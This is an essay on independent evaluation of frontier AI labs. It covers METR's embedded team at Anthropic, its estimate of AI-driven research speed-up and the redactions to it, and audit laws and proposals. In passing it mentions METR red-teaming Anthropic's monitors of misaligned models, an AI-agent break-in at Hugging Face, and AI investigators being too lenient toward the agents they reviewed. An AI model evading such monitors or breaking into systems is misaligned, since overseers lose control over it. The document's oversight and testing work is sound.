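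Another weakness of a broad verdict is that events rarely prove it wrong. If a reviewer calls the risk of catastrophe low and no catastrophe happens that year, that outcome is almost as likely under a risk of 1 in 20 as under a risk of 1 in 50,000. Another hospital could check the Michigan findings about Epic's sepsis model against its own records, but nobody can check METR's opinion of Anthropic that way. The company can also quote only the favourable part of that opinion to customers, investors and legislators.

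The best reply is that a society can't learn from a catastrophe after the fact if it is large enough, whereas a hospital can replace an alarm after discovering that it misses patients. Engineers estimate the odds of a nuclear meltdown before one happens by working out what would have to go wrong, testing the parts and combining the results. If outsiders decline to make this sort of judgement about AI, the public will have only the companies' own judgements, since companies must still decide whether to build and run the next model.

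If safety depends on how and where people use a model, evaluators need to examine more of the company than the products it sells, as METR recommends. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats. A test of the public product would have found the filters working. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on context, also want independent testers to warn of what adversaries could do with new models before anyone is harmed.

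The argument that AI products often don't work is now a weaker answer to fears of highly capable systems. In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that a model could pursue a goal competently enough to be dangerous, but the break-in at Hugging Face makes that much harder to doubt. Raji and colleagues' question of whether a product works is still a good one to ask about safeguards. When a company says that its monitors would stop a misaligned model, it is making a claim about a product, which an outsider can test. METR did this by attacking Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks. The attack gave the company particular faults to fix and gave METR evidence about how far to trust the claim that somebody would intervene.

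Outsiders can therefore do both broad and specific work, and the broad work is much better when it draws on the specific. The most useful parts of the October review are its specific observations that the monitoring looked weaker from inside and that the low risk depended mostly on the models' limits. Its overall verdict of "low" is a useful, informed opinion from people who had read one internal document, but it isn't enough to decide whether to build the next model. Better evidence about a whole company requires access that only the company can currently grant.

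## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the leading AI developers to slow down. He was responding to researchers who, according to CNBC, had left Anthropic and voiced concerns about existential threats from AI.

A company that promises to slow down needs a way to show others that it has. Amodei proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what its competitors did.

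### Accenture's team

The first embedded evaluators came from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that Faculty staff would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work. It said the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better arrangement, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

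NPR reported that Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. A harsh report on Claude could cost Accenture its fee and make Claude harder to sell to its clients. New York's hiring law bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the tool it audits, but no such rule covers Accenture's work at Anthropic. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which didn't mention it.

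It isn't clear how much Accenture's evaluators can see. NPR reported in September that they would have employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic gave that level of access only to METR and said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

### What Anthropic offered METR

Negotiations with METR were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On October 14, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

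Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This should help with a problem METR had in 2025, when it could interview only one volunteer before publishing its review of the company's first risk report.

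Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

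METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels.

| Level | Work and access | Permission to publish | Evaluator |
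|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. A right to refuse publication goes further than the redactions SecureBio's own rules normally allow. If a first-level evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is still working or whether Anthropic refused publication.

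### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI makes AI development much faster, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. The report came three weeks after the announcement about the six evaluators but wasn't their work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that the assessment was separate and had begun well before (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

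METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code written and records of spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's belief that nobody at Anthropic knew more about measuring the speed-up than the two researchers it worked with most closely. They also collected and analyzed data and commented on METR's work, so METR depended heavily on the people it was checking.

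The main measurement uses an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. The difference may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

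Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. METR writes that a clear acceleration would be surprising given diminishing returns and the industry's reliance on ever more computing power. The finding is slightly more credible because the evaluators had not expected it and so weren't just confirming what they already believed.

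METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace has doubled, on the simplest reading Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share means AI added about a quarter of the old pace. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

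Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

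The two figures can both be true. Suppose that staff work takes up half the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for computers to finish experiments takes up the other half. If the staff become 12 times as fast and the computers don't speed up, the job takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5, or about 0.54 of the original time, so the company improves its models about 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, but it shows how an employee could honestly report a twelvefold gain while the company moves less than twice as fast.

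METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. A shorter investigation might have ended with one of the earlier views.

METR also learned that Anthropic had been less sure in private than in public that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. The company's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested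 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The numerical difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. METR's companion review was more cautious, finding it only plausible that the July models had crossed an early-warning line.

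### What a reader can still check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish called this information commercially sensitive and said publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

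The explanation is more convincing here than for most redactions, because a detailed account of what makes AI research faster would help a competitor speed up its own. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and keeping its methods secret protects its commercial lead. Someone who sees only the public version can't tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business reasons.

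Anyone with access to Anthropic's released models can check part of the benchmark trend by running public tests on them and comparing the results. But thezvi points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no other change in pace. The evidence for a lasting acceleration depends partly on three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Adding new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on those models unless Anthropic releases them.

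They can also judge the index itself. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and progress may be faster on those than on open-ended work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. METR raises both points and also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, such as signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

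Readers have almost no way to check the causes, because testing the 80% figure, the claim about computing power or the conclusion about bottlenecks requires data that Anthropic removed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

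A public authority could read the full report without giving it to competitors. Regulators in the European Union already receive unredacted audits of large online platforms. In the United States, thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the METR report.

### Would the October terms have helped?

The six embedded evaluators work under better publication terms than the authors of the November report did.

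| | November assessment | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic may remove | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| What METR may say about it | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depend on it | Also whether the removal was justified |

Whether these terms would have made the November report more informative depends on the categories. CNA reports that they include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If those are the only ones, Anthropic could not have removed most of METR's evidence about training methods and efficiency. But Anthropic also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If one of the categories covers anything that might help a competitor, Anthropic could make most of the same cuts again.

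The right to call a redaction unjustified would still be useful, because readers who trust METR would learn a good deal from its opinion. In November, METR could tell readers that important evidence was missing, but its terms did not explicitly give it the right to say whether Anthropic should have removed that evidence.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. According to Clubic, Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The table compares METR's team with resident examiners at large American banks.

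| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with some subjects excluded |
| Power to force changes | Their agencies can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its executives | None beyond publishing |
| Numbers | Often dozens at the largest banks | Six |
| Rotation | Senior examiners usually move on after about five years | No announced rule |
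| Legal backing | Federal law, which a bank can't opt out of | An agreement with the company |
| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | METR publishes its own reports |

The comparison with bank examiners holds for access, since both see far more than the public does, but not for power. A bank examiner who finds a dangerous practice can start a process that forces the bank to stop, while METR can only tell the public and hope that somebody acts. Gyges overstates this difference by writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison, since that takes prosecutors and a court. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic describes its agreements with the METR team as enforceable, but that doesn't mean it has a legal duty to let the team stay.

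METR can publish its findings, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners. Examiners report to their agency, and the law generally bars both them and the bank from disclosing what they found. This secrecy works in banking because the agency can act on the report. Nobody has that power over Anthropic's risk decisions, so METR's influence depends on what it can say in public.

### Six people

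Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, while also designing their own tests. He still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing, and regards it as a pilot that Anthropic should expand as its models improve.

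He is right if an audit means a conclusion about the whole company. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and its AI agents produce far more text than six people could read. The evaluators can have other AI agents read it, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did, but the agents used in that investigation made mistakes and were too charitable to the agents they read about.

Small teams can still find specific faults. One METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and the small team behind the November assessment noticed the difference between the private and public estimates. Krell makes the same point about security audits, in which two auditors find real problems in the places they have time to check. They can't, however, vouch for the places they didn't check.

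More evaluators would help only if they looked in the right places. In 2012, American regulators had roughly 110 staff at JPMorgan Chase but none in the offices of the unit whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion. The evaluators at Anthropic will also need to choose which teams to watch, and the company's staff will influence that choice by what they mention and what they leave out because they assume it isn't important.

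### Growing too close

People who work beside a company's staff every day may start to share the staff's assumptions, as happened in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision, which found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating examiners is meant to limit this, and American law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leaving a post overseeing it. News reports on the METR agreement mention neither rotation nor a limit on later employment.

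METR was close to the AI companies before the embedding began. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and counts METR's free use of AI models as a form of payment. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through other organisations, to investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the investors intended the money for METR.

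These ties don't show that METR has softened its findings about Anthropic. It called the company's August argument about misalignment far from adequate, and in November it contradicted the impression the public risk report gave. However, two METR employees and a contractor admitted after the OpenAI investigation that their wish to preserve good relations with companies had affected some judgement calls, which gives readers reason to trust METR's criticisms of Anthropic more than its reassurances.

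The secrecy rules may make it harder for the rest of METR to notice if the six evaluators become too sympathetic to Anthropic. The evaluators can't share what they learn with other METR staff, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk that Anthropic's secrets will leak to its competitors, but it also prevents other staff from comparing the team's conclusions with the underlying evidence.

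### OpenAI's promise and dismissals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

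The public statements don't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, for example if the men had told an evaluator the information that OpenAI thought they had mishandled. It would then matter what they disclosed and whether the evaluator was already allowed to know it.

The dismissals could make outside evaluation harder, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him or to third parties. An embedded evaluator relies on employees to say which records exist and which official explanations to doubt. Employees who fear for their jobs may answer only the question they were asked. Anthropic's rule that staff may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague gives employees some protection, and the private interviews METR has proposed would give them more.

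The day after Balesni's post, OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors", would announce details within weeks, and remained committed to embedding them. The attack on OpenAI's monitoring that METR reported later in October was a short test of one system, not the work of a standing team. It is unclear which contracts OpenAI has signed since, and whether they let evaluators publish without its permission.

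## California's laws and the FRONTIER Act: who should choose and pay the evaluator

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and SecureBio had four days with Astra because OpenAI allowed no more. A law could give evaluators access that a company can't withdraw. In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors, and members of Congress have proposed a stronger federal one. Under all three, the examined company would still normally choose and pay the evaluator.

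### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both bills on September 9, 2026. The first, SB 813, creates an official status, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for AI auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. An IVO can be a company, a nonprofit or a university.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote it, but the first IVOs may be a year or more away. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for recognising an IVO and the procedure for suspending one. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

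No developer or deployer has to hire an IVO, and hiring one gives only modest legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early draft, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators dropped that presumption, which kept injured people's rights intact but removed companies' main reason to hire an IVO.

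An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The report needn't include any findings, so the public might not learn what the IVO found.

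McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, but Connecticut arguably acted earlier. In the spring, it enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An IVO's certificate would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

California's second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Anthropic follows its published safety framework would probably count, because California already requires large developers to follow theirs. METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up research probably wouldn't,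 and neither would an audit like Gender Shades, which tested public products uninvited.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies its certifications, its standard procedure and a description of its services. It doesn't have to pass a test of skill. The agency publishes the information with a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditor.

The rules of conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not examine a system they helped to design or run. They may not have a business relationship that would be expected to impair their objectivity. This could exclude a firm such as Accenture, which has a business promoting Anthropic's tools, from covered audits of Anthropic. Auditors also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the company in the area under audit. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An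 earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and start negotiating a job there days later.

Licensed accountants may instead follow their own profession's rules on independence. Registered auditors must give the company a signed report covering the results, recommended fixes and anything they couldn't examine. Accountants may instead provide an equivalent report under their professional standards. Neither the auditor nor the company has to publish the report. New York City's hiring law at least requires employers to post a summary.

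Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law also protects employees who report the auditor they work for to the state.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Unlike the California laws, it would require the largest developers to get outside assessments. The table gives the thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with revenue and spending totaled over the previous 36 months.

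| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | None required |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO, with a report at least every six months |

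A company could pass the yearly audit by faithfully following a weak plan. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the precautions are good enough. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO would therefore have to make the kind of broad judgement that METR found hard to support for Anthropic's July models. It would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which safety testers have no special expertise in doing.

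The company would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would send each report simultaneously to the company and to the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new Commerce Department official, so the company couldn't negotiate the wording first. The company would have to publish the report within 30 days. It could redact trade secrets, security details and a few other categories, but would have to describe and justify each cut. The Under Secretary could read the full version and would have to review any redaction that the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general objected to. Under such a rule, someone outside Anthropic and METR could have checked the cuts to METR's November report.

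The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment after a serious incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, outsiders could investigate only what OpenAI allowed. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could have ordered an assessment by an IVO.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order or up to 90 days under a final order, which the Secretary could renew on a new finding. Companies could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the assessment rules and up to $10 million for defying a suspension.

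The developer would pick its own IVO, but only from those the Commerce Department had licensed. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate method. The yearly auditor would need no licence, but neither it nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the company failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing. But the bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO could lose its licence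 but wouldn't have to compensate the victims.

The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The bill's sponsors evidently think the supply of evaluators could be a problem, because the bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

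The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of frontier models. California's two new laws impose duties on auditors and a state agency, so they would probably remain in force.

In September, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

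### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has written its own bill and shown it to several congressional offices. Politico obtained the text in October. The bill would require developers to test their most advanced models, disclose the results and have independent evaluators periodically examine both the company and its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment didn't depend on the outcome. Evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

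Evaluators would register with the department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects this to cause a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least bothersome audit (quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). He still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred it to the FRONTIER Act in two respects: it specifies that auditors work continuously, and it has better rules on their access to information.

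Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for a lenient evaluator (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He promised proposals on requirements for evaluators and said Anthropic would revise the section that overrides state laws, to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. In October the bill was still a discussion draft.

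### The White House accord

On September 29, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

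The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract for an audit that takes years.

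The companies can also hire almost anyone. The accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Avani Desai, who heads an auditing firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise, one with a rigorous examination and the other with a superficial one. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap.

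### The European Code of Practice

Europe has a more specific rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators, as NPR reported. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign and follow to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to outside evaluation.

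Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each serious risk that the Code covers, in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt from external testing for a risk if it can show that the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the full process. It is also exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

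To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, adequate information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. The company must give them enough access and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, while SecureBio had four business days with Astra. After release, the company must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models that are similarly safe. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. This protection is a version of the safe harbor researchers have sought in the United States.

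The second exception is easier to abuse, because a company that offers poor terms may attract no qualified evaluators and then report that it found none. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in another way that they comply with the Act.

| Rule | What AI companies must do | Who approves evaluators | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Nothing | California recognises IVOs | Law, with rules due by January 2028 |
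| AB 1405 | Nothing | Nobody, but auditors must register | Law, with registration required from January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers get yearly audits, and very large ones also hire an IVO | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Bill, in committee when last listed |
| Anthropic's draft | Get periodic outside evaluations | Nobody, but evaluators register | Discussion draft |
| White House accord | Hire an external auditor, by promise only | Nobody | Agreed, with a deadline of December 31 |
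| EU Code | Signatories get outside tests, with two exceptions | The company checks qualifications | In use, but signing is voluntary |

### Why a fixed fee is not enough

California's laws, the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit and Anthropic's draft all let the company pay its evaluator. SB 813 and the two federal texts also bar fees that depend on the result. This prevents an outright bribe, but the evaluator still has a reason to please the company, which may hire it again.

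Suppose an auditor expects to earn $5 million from a client over the next few years, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. That report would cost the auditor $2 million on average. If the auditor softened the report, there would be a 5% chance of someone finding out, which would cost it $10 million in lost business, or $0.5 million on average. An auditor who cared only about money would soften the report, even if the fee were fixed in advance.

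With these invented figures, either of two reforms would make an honest report cheaper for the auditor than a softened one. If someone other than the company being audited assigned the auditor, a harsh report would no longer put future fees at risk, so honesty would cost nothing. If inspectors rechecked enough work to raise the chance of discovery to 25%, softening the report would cost $2.5 million, more than honesty.

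Concern for their reputations should make auditors more honest than the example suggests, though it isn't always enough. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall how Arthur Andersen, one of the most respected accounting firms in America, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They point to other temptations, such as owning shares in the company or hoping for a job there.

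Letting companies choose has advantages, because a developer knows which skills are needed to evaluate its model and will share secrets more readily with people it trusts. But as thezvi points out, the evaluator a company picks may be the government's only source of information from inside that company. Who chooses matters even when companies don't pay, since unpaid evaluators such as METR still want to stay on good terms with them.

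### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

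Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made up numbers so that plants would pass.

The economists took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules. Four things changed for those plants:

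- The experimenters assigned auditors at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover an honest audit.
- Independent technicians revisited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which the economists call back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from their incentives, not from better people taking the job. The plants also polluted less in response.

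The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all together. A reform that copied only the central payment or only the random assignment might achieve much less than 80%.

The result probably carries over well to AI tests that a second team can repeat. An inspector could rerun SecureBio's prompts to see whether a model refuses them, or recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios, and compare the results with the evaluator's. The FRONTIER Act would allow something close to a back-check, since the Under Secretary could order an assessment to reproduce an earlier one. But the bill doesn't require such checks, and an auditor who doesn't expect one has less to fear from misreporting.

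The Gujarat approach carries over less well to a verdict such as "the risk of catastrophe is low". In Gujarat, technicians could check an auditor's reading by measuring the smoke from the same chimney. No instrument measures catastrophic risk, so if two honest evaluators disagreed, nobody could tell which one deserved the bonus. Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure pollution but were not doing it honestly. AI evaluators often lack the time, the access or a reliable method, and changing who pays them would not solve those problems.

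### Other ways to choose and pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company, which they compare to what large American companies pay for financial audits. The nonprofit would move assessors to a different company after a set period, so that no assessor depended on one client.

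A common fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on any one company, but it could become the only buyer of evaluations. An evaluator whose methods the fund's managers disliked would then have no other customers. The proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, provide the initial money. Evaluators might then worry less about annoying one company and more about annoying the whole industry. A compulsory levy would help, because companies couldn't threaten to stop paying.

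With public funding, evaluators would depend on the government instead of the industry, and the government has its own disputes with AI companies. According to Reuters, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June. Officials could hurt a company by sending it a hostile evaluator, or help it by sending a lenient one or none. Giving evaluators secure multi-year budgets and the freedom to publish would reduce this danger but not remove it.

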